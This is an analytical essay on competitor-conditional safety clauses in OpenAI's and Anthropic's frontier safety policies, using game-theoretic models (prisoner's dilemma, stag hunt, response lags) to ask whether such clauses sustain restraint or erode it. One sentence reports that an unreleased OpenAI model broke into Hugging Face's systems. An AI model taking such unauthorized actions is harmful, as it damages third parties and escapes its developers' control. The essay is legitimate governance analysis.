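# Safety clauses that depend on competitors: whether they sustain restraint among AI developers or lower the common standard

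## The problem and the game theory it needs

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its policy on which safeguards its most capable AI models must have. In the announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier AI developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It attached conditions, including that it would publicly acknowledge any such change. A provision like this, which makes a developer's safeguards depend on its rivals' conduct, is a competitor-conditional clause. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, has also written its rivals' conduct into its safety policy.

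OpenAI's sentence can be read in two ways. It may be a promise that OpenAI will keep its safeguards for as long as its rivals keep theirs, and a warning that if a rival weakens its safeguards, OpenAI will too. The policy gives this reading a little support. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to stay more protective than the rival it is responding to, "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". This suggests that OpenAI had the danger in mind, but not whether the clause averts it.

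The other reading is that OpenAI gave itself permission in advance to relax its safeguards. Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected reactions of this kind in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, read the line as a warning of a race to the bottom and concluded that nothing OpenAI says about safety is "carved in stone". Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, thought the race was already speeding up.

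Both camps agree about what OpenAI is allowed to do, but they disagree about what rivals will do once they know it. That is a question about incentives, which the wording cannot settle.

### What a frontier safety framework is

OpenAI's policy is a frontier safety framework, a voluntary policy in which a developer describes dangerous capabilities that its models might acquire, sets a threshold for each, and ties safeguards to the thresholds. By late 2025 at least 12 companies had published or announced one, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an expert assessment of the field. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the core of these documents as "if-then commitments", which require a developer to take specified measures if a model has a specified capability.

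OpenAI's rules on biological and chemical weapons are an example. A model reaches the High threshold if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI must then protect the model against theft, and must have working safeguards against misuse before it releases the model to the public. A model reaches the higher Critical threshold if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be adequate. The framework covers harms on the scale of a disaster that kills or seriously injures thousands, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

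These frameworks are not entirely voluntary. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that the frontier companies committed at the Seoul AI summit to having them, and that the EU AI Act and California's SB-53 increasingly require them. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on how its practices line up with those laws, and kept the Preparedness Framework for its wider approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements. Those further practices are the ones a company can drop on its own. At OpenAI, a group of safety leaders makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the result, but neither rivals nor the public have a vote.

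### Why a developer might want to relax

Safeguards take money and time. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, three researchers then at OpenAI, list the expenses in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019): testing, research into a system's effects, limits on what the product may do, and lucrative systems that the company decides not to build. Delay adds to these expenses. If the first company to market wins customers who find it hard to switch, or gets scarce chips and researchers before anyone else, a few months of extra testing may cost far more than the testers' salaries.

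Recent figures are scarce, but they also suggest that safety measures burden developers. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring of its models adds a computing overhead of about 20%. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that the company has repeatedly given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also expects a shift of focus towards safety to require some sacrifice, though he thinks it worthwhile, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). Executives have reasons to say that their caution requires sacrifice, so their testimony is weaker evidence than the overhead figure.

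How much a developer loses by delaying is still an open question. Askell and colleagues concede that late entrants often do better than pioneers, since they can learn from the pioneer's mistakes and free-ride on its research. They present their analysis as a study of the more pessimistic cases, in which being first is at least moderately valuable. Most of what follows about competitor-conditional clauses rests on the same assumption, because nobody would need a clause to excuse speed if speed had no value.

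Safeguards benefit many people outside the company that adopts them. If a model helps someone release a pathogen, most of the victims will be neither customers nor shareholders of the company that built the model. Economists call such effects on third parties externalities, and expect firms to spend too little on preventing them. Liability law can make the firm pay for part of the harm, but a company cannot pay more than it has, and the damages from a disaster of the size OpenAI's framework describes could exceed that. A careful developer also lowers the risk to its rivals, who pay nothing for its safeguards.

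Together, these mean that one developer's choice affects the others' incentives. If a company speeds up by spending less on safety, its expected place in the race improves and everyone else's gets worse, which gives the others a reason to make the same cut. This is the "race to the bottom" that Marcus and Tegmark warned about, and it can start without any clause that depends on competitors. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* describes the same pressure on safety policies, with companies pushed to match a competitor that adopts a weaker or less verifiable trigger for its safeguards.

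Drug companies also profit from being early, yet they do not race to the bottom. According to Askell and colleagues, the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and the market have together raised the minimum standard to a level most people accept. These forces constrained AI developers much less in 2019, and the laws that now require frameworks are new.

### Two developers and one table

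Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its simplest tool is a table. In this example, two developers, A and B, each have a model that has crossed a dangerous threshold. Each can either keep its safeguards or relax them, and these options are called strategies. Each combination of strategies gives each developer a payoff, a number for how good that developer considers the outcome, counting revenue, market position and the risk of disaster. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

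| | B keeps safeguards | B relaxes |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps safeguards** | 4, 4 | 0, 6 |
| **A relaxes** | 6, 0 | 2, 2 |

If both developers keep their safeguards, neither gains an advantage and the risk stays low, so each gets 4. If both relax them, neither gains an advantage but the risk is higher, so each gets 2. If only one relaxes, it gets 6, because it takes customers and lead time from its rival while the rival's safeguards still limit part of the risk. The rival gets 0, because it has paid for its safeguards and lost customers but still faces the danger. The numbers are illustrative, and only their order matters in a single round.

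A's best reply is the strategy that gives A the highest payoff given what B does. If B keeps, A gets 4 by keeping and 6 by relaxing. If B relaxes, A gets 0 by keeping and 2 by relaxing. Relaxing is A's best reply in both cases, which makes it a dominant strategy. The table is symmetric, so the same holds for B. Both therefore relax and get 2 each.

That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. It is the only one in this game, yet both developers would prefer the top left cell, where each gets 4. The game is a prisoner's dilemma, meaning that each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer joint restraint to joint defection.

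In such a game, trusting B gives A no reason to keep its own safeguards. Let *p* be the probability that A assigns to B keeping its safeguards. A's expected payoff is 4*p* if it keeps its own and 6*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 4*p* + 2, if it relaxes them. Relaxing is worth 2 more whatever the value of *p*, so A does better by relaxing even when it is certain that B will not.

The game changes if the payoff from relaxing alone is only 3, perhaps because customers punish it or because the lead is short-lived. If B relaxes, A should still relax, since 2 beats 0. But if B keeps, A now does better to keep, since 4 beats 3. Neither strategy is dominant any more, and the game has two pure-strategy equilibria, one in which both keep and one in which both relax. This is a stag hunt, named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, while any one of them can leave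 to catch a hare. Economists also call it an assurance game, because each player lacks assurance that the other will keep.

In the stag hunt, a developer's better choice depends on how much it trusts its rival. Keeping is still worth 4*p*, but relaxing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which is *p* + 2, so keeping is better only if *p* exceeds two thirds. A developer that thinks its rival is 60% likely to show restraint will relax, even though it would prefer that both held firm, and its rival may be reasoning in the same way. Askell and colleagues name five factors that favour cooperation, which correspond to the level of trust and the four payoffs in this calculation.

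### Which game are developers in?

Public discussion usually assumes the prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to a petition in which more than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked for an international framework to slow development. The argument is that AI may be safer if everyone slows together, but whoever slows alone risks defeat. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said of rivalry between countries: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Both statements fit the stag hunt just as well, because in either game the best response to a rival that doesn't slow down is to keep going too.

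A developer that was sure its rival would hold back would do the same in a stag hunt but take the lead in a prisoner's dilemma. Developers and officials mostly talk about the danger of slowing down alone, which is no evidence of what they would do if they were sure their rivals would slow down too. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theoretic test scenarios for AI models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts. A decision about safeguards at the frontier plausibly has elements of both.

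A third possibility is that developers do not prefer joint restraint to joint relaxation, although the table assumes they do (4 against 2). In a single round of the race game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two unsafe players get 2 each and two safe players get 1 each. Game theorists call this ordering Deadlock, and in it joint restraint leaves both players worse off than joint relaxation. The ranking can change only because risk builds up over the whole race. Two players who are always safe expect a total of 59 each, while two who are always unsafe expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of escaping ruin. Joint safety therefore gives the higher expected total once the chance of ruin passes roughly 13%. Developers that think the danger is well below the break-even point for their own business will see no dilemma, whatever the public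 thinks of the risk.

### Play that goes on

Developers release models several times a year and watch what their competitors release. This makes their situation a repeated game, in which the same players face the same table in every round and can see what happened before. A strategy is then a rule for the whole course of play, such as "keep safeguards until the other relaxes, then relax as well". Because a rival can follow such a rule, relaxing today may change what it does tomorrow, and a developer that gets the 6 in the table now may receive lower payoffs in later rounds.

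The discount factor, usually written δ (delta), determines how much the later loss matters. It is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of next round's payoff relative to this round's. A payoff two rounds away is weighted by δ², and so on. A developer that gets 4 in every round values all its payoffs together at 4 + 4δ + 4δ² + … = 4/(1 − δ). At δ = 0.9 that is 40, against 20 for a developer that gets 2 in every round. At δ = 0.5 the totals are 8 and 4, so a one-off gain of 2 from relaxing first is much larger relative to them.

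The discount factor, δ, combines a company's patience with the chance that there will be another round on similar terms. A company that expects to run out of money within a year has a low δ, and so does one that expects the next model to decide the race.

The sizes of the payoffs now matter as well as their order. With these payoffs, two developers who took turns relaxing alone would each average 3 a round, halfway between 6 and 0, which is less than the 4 each gets from steady restraint.

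### The question

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when profit-seeking firms would slow to a safe pace without government intervention. A firm that slows down may face a competitor that does not, which tempts every firm to keep racing. But rivals who share an interest in avoiding a disaster can also end up restraining each other. With competitor-conditional clauses, each developer also publishes a rule for how its own safeguards will respond to the other's conduct. It does so before the choice between slowing down and racing arises, so the other can read the rule and plan around it.

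The question is then which outcomes are equilibria when such clauses are in force, and which of these developers would reach. Whether joint restraint is an equilibrium depends on the payoffs, the discount factor and how the clauses affect both. Whether developers would reach it and stay there also depends on what each believes about the other and how well it can see what the other has done. Those who read OpenAI's sentence as a promise are right only if joint restraint is an equilibrium and developers would reach and maintain it. Those who read it as permission could be right if the clauses prevent joint restraint from being an equilibrium, or if they leave it an equilibrium but make it fragile.

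Judging whether a clause sustains or erodes restraint also requires comparing it with what developers would do without one. In the one-round table above, both developers relax their safeguards even without a clause, so there is no restraint for a clause to erode. A clause can erode restraint only if some developers would otherwise have kept their safeguards, whether from conviction, from fear of the law, or because their payoffs are those of a stag hunt.

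## What the published clauses say

Competitor-conditional clauses take three forms. A relaxation clause lets a developer loosen its safeguards if a rival ships a dangerous system without comparable ones. A conditional-restraint clause requires a developer to delay or hold back only if it has evidence of certain facts about its rivals, for instance that they are being careful too. An upward-matching clause commits a developer to adopt a rival's better safeguard. OpenAI's policy contains a relaxation clause, and Anthropic's contains two conditional-restraint clauses and an upward-matching clause.

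To plan around a clause, a rival needs to know its type, what event or finding brings it into effect (the trigger), how strong the evidence must be, and who judges that evidence. It also needs to know what the developer may do next, how far the safeguards could fall, and whether they will be restored. OpenAI and Anthropic answer some of these questions much better than others.

### OpenAI's relaxation clause

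In its April 2025 announcement, OpenAI described the trigger as another developer releasing a high-risk system. The trigger in the framework itself is wider and covers rivals that "develop or release" a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, so a model that a rival only uses internally could count.

OpenAI's reasoning rests on marginal risk, the risk a system adds to that already posed by other available systems. If anyone can get help with a pathogen from a rival's unguarded model, OpenAI prevents less harm by refusing to give the same help. This argument is strongest for misuse, because a terrorist needs only one model. It is weaker for the danger that a model acts harmfully against its developer's wishes, which the framework also covers. A rival's misaligned model does not make OpenAI's safer, so the risks from the two models add up.

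Before changing anything, OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done. That rules out acting on a rumour, but OpenAI does not specify what evidence would be enough, and no outsider has to agree. The company's leadership presumably makes the final decision, as usual.

OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires, but only "in that capability area", so a rival's poor safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks would not excuse weaker protection against biological weapons. The clause permits OpenAI to respond but does not require it to, so a rival cannot be certain that it would.

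To use this permission, OpenAI must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must acknowledge the change publicly, though the framework sets no notice period. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim. If the rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI's could be weak and still be more protective. The condition on overall risk might keep OpenAI from weakening its safeguards that far, but for misuse, that condition also becomes easier to meet as the rival's model becomes more dangerous.

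The framework has no rule for restoring safeguards after OpenAI lowers them. If the rival later adopts strong safeguards, the floor requires OpenAI to raise its own again to exceed them. But if the rival withdraws its model, the clause does not clearly oblige OpenAI to return to its original level.

Rivals' conduct also affects OpenAI's ordinary decisions about safeguards. When the company's group of safety leaders judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models and any public evidence of how those companies protect them. The group could therefore find modest safeguards sufficient because similar models are already available, without OpenAI announcing an adjustment. OpenAI does not explain how this test fits with the stricter conditions in its relaxation clause.

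*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside review, criticised much of the April 2025 text but approved of the section on marginal risk. The reviewer did not trust OpenAI to stay more protective than its rivals, but thought that a public promise to share evidence was better than none and that the section might make it easier for OpenAI to admit its safeguards were inadequate. The reviewer also thought the framework too weak to constrain OpenAI much. For a model with High capability, safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and a company could loosen its practices a good deal without visibly breaking that standard. If so, OpenAI might seldom need the marginal risk clause.

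### Whether OpenAI's clause still applies

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). One of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and another, Astra, seemed close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes new monitoring and security measures and says the company needs an approach that goes beyond the current framework, but it does not mention the relaxation clause.

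The April 2025 text appears to have stayed in force until at least early December. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classed Astra as the company's first model to reach the Critical threshold, and linked to the April 2025 page for the framework being applied. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still "working on a framework" for its newer practices. In 2025 OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, but it seems not to have done so. Rivals can therefore read the current clause but have little assurance that the next version will contain it.

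If OpenAI used the clause, it would still have legal duties. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a legal-compliance document from May 2026, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds further safeguards. The document covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, a much lower threshold than the thousands of deaths in the Preparedness Framework. A rival's carelessness would not obviously cancel these duties. But OpenAI makes the first judgement of which risks are acceptable, so how much the duties restrain it depends on how closely regulators check that judgement.

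### Anthropic's earlier promise

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) begins with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risks below acceptable levels. This commitment was conditional. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic about the later rewrite, points out that the company could always revise the policy. Anthropic had also specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones.

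That warning made the earlier policy similar to OpenAI's, in that Anthropic's safeguards held by default but careless rivals could give it a reason to loosen them. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which works differently. It has revised the text four times since. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current when it updated its policy page on 2 December.

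Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its own plans include keeping protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as its present ones, which include automatic filters on what the model will answer, access controls, and rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters. Because this plan does not depend on rivals, it sets a firmer minimum than OpenAI's, which moves with the least careful competitor.

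Anthropic's recommendations for the industry go further. For example, once AI can automate AI research, a developer should be able to make a strong case that using or stealing its models will not make anyone significantly more able to cause a catastrophe, including users backed by the most powerful states. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following these recommendations unilaterally.

### Why Anthropic changed its policy

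Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem, in which the total risk depends on what several developers do. If one paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on with weak ones, Anthropic argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

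A company that paused alone plausibly could lose its position, which is the cell of the payoff table where the developer that keeps its safeguards gets 0. The claim that the world would also be less safe depends on the further premise that the company, while at the frontier, reduces risk by more than it adds through its own models and the pressure it puts on everyone else. Anthropic may be right about this in its own case. But any developer that thinks itself more responsible than its rivals can make the same argument, and if all of them do, none will pause.

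The main criticism of the rewrite is that Anthropic made an unconditional promise conditional. Anthropic concedes much of this, writing that its previous policy committed it to acceptable risk levels "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". That is hard to reconcile with the personal post, whose writer stresses that Anthropic had always left itself a way out if rivals did not follow. The writer expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people, and admitted that they could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was binding itself.

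A more exact charge would be that both promises were conditional, but Anthropic used to need a reason to loosen its safeguards and now has to delay only if there is evidence for doing so.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, though, they thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow. They valued the risk reports that Anthropic now has to publish on its models, but noted that these still rely largely on the company's own account. They thought that whether the change does good overall depends on how Anthropic implements it and how other companies react.

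The argument for honesty is persuasive if Anthropic would have abandoned its old promise under pressure, because rivals then lost only a false assurance. If Anthropic would have kept the promise, rewriting it removed some real restraint. Nobody outside the company can easily tell which is true.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

An appendix to the policy describes three scenarios in which Anthropic's duties depend on its competitors.

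| | Anthropic in the lead | Competitors with strong safety measures | General upleveling |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Type of clause** | Conditional restraint | Conditional restraint | Upward matching |
| **Trigger** | Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and no competitor will soon have one | Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk | A competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost |
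| **Standard of proof** | Clear evidence | Strong evidence | Strong evidence |
| **What Anthropic must do** | Have a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, as far as it can tell | Make a significant effort to match or exceed the safeguard |
| **Duty to delay** | Yes, while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead | Yes, until it matches them | Not necessarily |

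A model is "highly capable" in this narrow sense if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also qualifies if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling means two years' worth of progress in one, so if models normally improved by the equivalent of a ninefold increase in computing power each year, they would have to improve about 81-fold in a year. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that a steady or slowing overall rate of progress does not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

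Anthropic's duties to delay that depend on competitors therefore do not apply to a model that is dangerous in some other way, such as one that helps a well-funded team design a new pathogen. For such a model, Anthropic still has its own plans and its duty to copy better safeguards.

The two conditional-restraint clauses also leave a gap. Suppose that Anthropic and a careless or secretive competitor are both close to a highly capable model. Neither clause requires Anthropic to delay, because it is not clearly in the lead and lacks strong evidence that every close competitor is careful. Anthropic's collective-action argument describes this situation, in which the race is tightest, so the gap is deliberate.

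Anthropic can leave the first scenario more easily than it can enter it. The duty begins only when the company has clear evidence that no competitor is close, but it ends as soon as the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. But safeguards can return more easily than under OpenAI's clause, because the duty applies again if Anthropic regains a clear lead or if all its close competitors turn out to be careful.

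Anthropic decides for itself whether a scenario applies, and admits that it will often lack the information and have to use its best judgement. The appendix does not require it to announce the decision, although it must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It must have an outside reviewer examine that report only if the report covers a highly capable model and omits information that a safety researcher would consider important. Otherwise, a review takes place only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an Anthropic oversight body, requests one or the company chooses to have one.

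Stricter rules apply when Anthropic relies on marginal risk. If it judges that systems like its own impose a high risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly by what others are doing anyway, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', what the benefits of continuing are, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. When the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Trust must approve the report, in addition to the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. These rules are closer to a relaxation clause, since they govern how Anthropic may use rivals' conduct to justify a risk. They require more internal approval than OpenAI's clause, but they do not require Anthropic to stay more protective than the rival it cites.

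Anthropic may soon add to these clauses. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the company plans a separate framework on the speed of AI development by mid-January 2027.

### When evidence about rivals is missing

If a rival releases a powerful model and publishes nothing about its safeguards, OpenAI's relaxation clause does not permit OpenAI to loosen its own safeguards, because it cannot rigorously confirm that the rival's are weak. Anthropic's conditional-restraint clause does not require Anthropic to delay, because it has no strong evidence that the rival's safeguards are good. The clauses place the burden of proof on opposite sides, even though both companies have the same information about the rival.

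Let *c* be the probability that a rival is careful and *e* the probability that the developer can prove whether it is. For simplicity, assume *e* is the same for careful and careless rivals. A relaxation clause frees the developer only if the rival is careless and the developer can prove it, so the clause binds with probability 1 − (1 − *c*)*e*. A conditional-restraint clause binds only if the rival is careful and the developer can prove it, which has probability *ce*. The relaxation clause is therefore more likely to bind, by a margin of 1 − *e*, the probability that the developer lacks proof.

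If *c* is 0.7 and *e* is 0.4, the relaxation clause binds the developer 88% of the time and the conditional-restraint clause 28% of the time. With perfect information, each would bind it 70% of the time.

The difference grows with the number of close competitors, because Anthropic needs strong evidence about every one of them, and a single secretive company is enough to remove the duty. If there are four, and Anthropic has an independent 80% chance of getting that evidence about each, it has a 41% chance of getting it about all four.

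Anthropic might still hold back when no clause obliges it to. In its policy, the company says it would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases, and version 3.1 made its freedom to pause more explicit. But rivals cannot rely on a pause that Anthropic has not committed to. They have similar reason for caution about OpenAI, which keeps its safeguards in place by default but only at a level that its own staff consider sufficient.

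The collective-action argument does not fully explain why Anthropic chose this default. It explains why a developer would want to be free of its commitment when rivals are careless, which a relaxation clause allows, but not why it should also be free when it does not know whether they are. One possible defence is that carelessness is hard to prove from outside, so a developer with a relaxation clause might have to wait while a reckless rival pulled ahead. The strength of this defence depends on how often secrecy hides carelessness rather than reflects ordinary commercial caution.

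The choice of default also changes what rivals gain by being open. A careful rival has little to gain from OpenAI by publishing evidence of its safeguards, because OpenAI's safeguards should hold anyway, though the evidence could protect it against a mistaken accusation. It has more to gain from Anthropic, since its evidence could help bring a duty to delay into effect. Anthropic seems to want this, and says its commitments may help prevent a race to the bottom if other developers invest in "legible demonstrations" that they put safety first. Under OpenAI's clause, a careless rival has a reason to stay silent, because OpenAI may then be unable to prove anything and the rival keeps its advantage.

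## How matching can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt

In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer gains by relaxing its safeguards whatever its rival does. A relaxation clause might change this, because a developer that relaxes can no longer count on its rival's safeguards staying in place.

With the payoffs used earlier, a developer that relaxes its safeguards always gains 2 and reduces its rival's payoff by 4. Relaxing therefore leaves the developer better off if it has no effect on the rival's choice. But if it makes the rival relax too, the developer also loses 4 and would have done better to keep its safeguards. The argument that competitor-conditional clauses sustain restraint depends on this comparison.

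### The response lag

Suppose each developer chooses one of two policies for the coming period. It can relax its safeguards from the start, or it can match, which means keeping them unless the other developer relaxes, in which case it relaxes too. Matching takes time, because the developer has to notice what its rival did, confirm it, decide how to respond and change its product. The response lag, λ, is the share of the period during which the developer that relaxed first has an advantage.

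Against a matcher, that developer gets 6 for a share λ of the period and 2 for the rest, so its payoff is 6λ + 2(1 − λ), or 2 + 4λ. The matcher gets 0 for the share λ and 2 for the rest, so its payoff is 2(1 − λ), or 2 − 2λ.

| | B matches | B relaxes |
|---|---|---|
| **A matches** | 4, 4 | 2 − 2λ, 2 + 4λ |
| **A relaxes** | 2 + 4λ, 2 − 2λ | 2, 2 |

If the response is immediate, λ is 0 and a developer that relaxes against a matcher gets only 2. Matching is then weakly dominant, meaning that it never yields less than relaxing and yields more when the other developer also matches.

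When the lag λ is between 0 and ½, the game is a stag hunt. At λ = 0.25, a developer facing a matcher gets 4 by matching and 3 by relaxing, so it should match. If its rival relaxes from the start, it gets 1.5 by matching and 2 by relaxing, so it should relax. Joint restraint and joint relaxation are therefore both equilibria.

Above ½, relaxing first pays more than 4 even though the rival eventually responds, and the developers are back in a prisoner's dilemma.

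The limit of ½ comes from the illustrative payoffs. Compared with joint relaxation, joint restraint yields 2 more and relaxing alone yields 4 more, and the limit is the ratio of these two gains. The response has to be faster when a short lead is worth more. If relaxing alone yielded 10 instead of 6, for example, the limit would fall to ¼.

In *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount*, Sen (1967) called a prisoner's dilemma with many players the "isolation paradox" and contrasted it with the "assurance problem", which is equivalent to a stag hunt. Hammond (2008), in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*, argues that a utilitarian should want to turn any isolation paradox into an assurance problem, and considers doing so by changing the players' preferences or beliefs. Matching requires neither change because it alters the consequences of relaxing safety standards, so developers can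 be as selfish as before.

### How much trust it takes

In a stag hunt, each developer's best choice still depends on what it expects the other to do. Let *p* be the probability that A assigns to B being a matcher. A expects 4*p* + (2 − 2λ)(1 − *p*) from matching and (2 + 4λ)*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from relaxing, so matching is better if *p* is greater than λ/(1 − λ). At λ = 0.25, A must be more than one third confident that B is a matcher. At λ = 0.4 it must be more than two thirds confident, and as λ approaches ½ it must be nearly certain.

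Game theorists use risk dominance to compare two equilibria when players are unsure which to expect. In a symmetric game with two strategies, an equilibrium is risk-dominant if its strategy is the better choice against a rival that is equally likely to pick either. Joint restraint is therefore risk-dominant if λ/(1 − λ) is less than ½, that is, if λ is below ⅓. Between ⅓ and ½, joint restraint is still an equilibrium and gives both developers a higher payoff than joint relaxation, but a developer with no idea what its rival will do is better off relaxing.

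Risk dominance can also affect which behaviour spreads. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, model a population of developers who tend to copy whoever is doing better. In a large population of this kind, a lone adopter of the risk-dominant strategy is more likely to convert everyone else than a lone adopter of the other strategy. This result is at most a hint about frontier developers, since there are only a handful of them, but it is a reason to treat ⅓ as the more useful target for a response lag.

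### The argument and its premises

The case for assurance, then, has four premises:

1. Each developer believes that the other will relax if it relaxes, and will otherwise keep its safeguards.
2. The response comes quickly.
3. The response costs the developer that relaxed first more than it gained.
4. Both developers prefer joint restraint to joint relaxation.

If all four are true, joint restraint is an equilibrium. Joint relaxation usually remains one too, so the developers still need enough trust to reach the better outcome.

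The threat to relax is credible because, once a rival has relaxed, a developer gets 2 by following and 0 by holding out, so it would want to carry out the threat. This is unusual. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) analyses threats that the threatener would rather not carry out, and which therefore need some commitment to make them credible.

The promise to keep safeguards for as long as the rival does is harder to believe, because a developer that breaks it gets 6 until the rival responds. Schelling treats threats and promises as two aspects of one tactic, and gives an example of a threat that fails unless a promise accompanies it. Myerson (2018) quantifies this in *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence*. A threat's deterrent value is proportional to the probability that the threatener carries it out after a provocation, minus the probability that it does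 the same thing without one. In this game, with an immediate response, that difference must exceed ½ to deter a developer, because it gains 2 by relaxing and loses 4 when its rival responds. If a developer is 80% likely to relax after its rival does, but 40% likely to relax anyway, the difference is only 0.4, so its rival does better by relaxing first.

OpenAI also weakens the threat by writing only that it "may adjust". Let *q* be the probability that it would adjust, and assume that it would otherwise leave its safeguards unchanged. The rival's expected loss from relaxing first is now 4*q*(1 − λ), which must be more than 2 to deter the rival. At λ = 0.25, *q* must be above two thirds, and at λ = 0.4 above five sixths.

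OpenAI's conditions make such confidence hard to justify. The condition about overall risk limits the company most where responding would be most dangerous. That is sensible, but it makes the clause a weaker deterrent.

**Speed.** If a period lasts six months, a lag of ½ gives the matcher three months to respond, and a lag of ⅓ gives it two. If the period shrinks to three months because developers start releasing major models that often, a two-month response has a lag of ⅔, which is too slow. The effective lag is also longer than the calendar delay if customers who moved to the less careful developer stay there after the matcher responds, because the advantage continues. OpenAI's clause sets no deadline for responding, and its requirement to rigorously confirm the rival's conduct adds to the delay.

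To wait before responding, a developer must also be able to survive the lag. Jervis (1978) makes this point about states in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. A state that would lose little if another exploited it can wait to see what the other does, while one that would lose everything has reason to act first.

Jervis illustrates this with the American debate over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States had enough of a margin to be safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would be catastrophic. In the matching game, the developer that waits loses only 2λ compared with relaxing at once. A company that expects a few weeks' lead to decide the whole race would expect to lose much more, and might not be willing to wait.

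A threat can work even if it would not hurt the rival more than the side that carries it out. Its effect depends on how the rival's loss compares with the rival's own gain. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, sets out to disprove the common view that a threat must hurt the rival more, and Schelling rejects that view too.

OpenAI's floor limits that loss, because a company that must stay more protective than its rival can never match it completely. If a full response would take 4 from the rival but the company could take only half of that, the rival would lose 2 and gain 2, and even an immediate response would not reliably deter it. A rival that sells to different customers might lose even less. Carrying out the threat also exposes the public to two poorly guarded models instead of one.

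**Shared preference for restraint.** If both developers would rather relax together than hold back together, as in Deadlock, a matching response gives the rival an outcome it likes better than joint restraint. The response is therefore no penalty, and it cannot sustain restraint, however fast or certain it is.

### What writing it down adds

A developer without a clause could respond to a careless rival in the same way, and its rivals would probably expect it to, because matching them would be in its interest. Publishing the clause therefore adds little to the threat.

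The clause could add more to the promise, because naming the circumstances in which OpenAI may loosen its safeguards implies that it will not loosen them merely because they are expensive. Rivals have to decide how much weight to give this. Slantchev lists reducing one's own freedom of action as one way to make a commitment credible, but the word "may" leaves OpenAI with every option it had before. The company can also rewrite the whole framework, as it is now doing.

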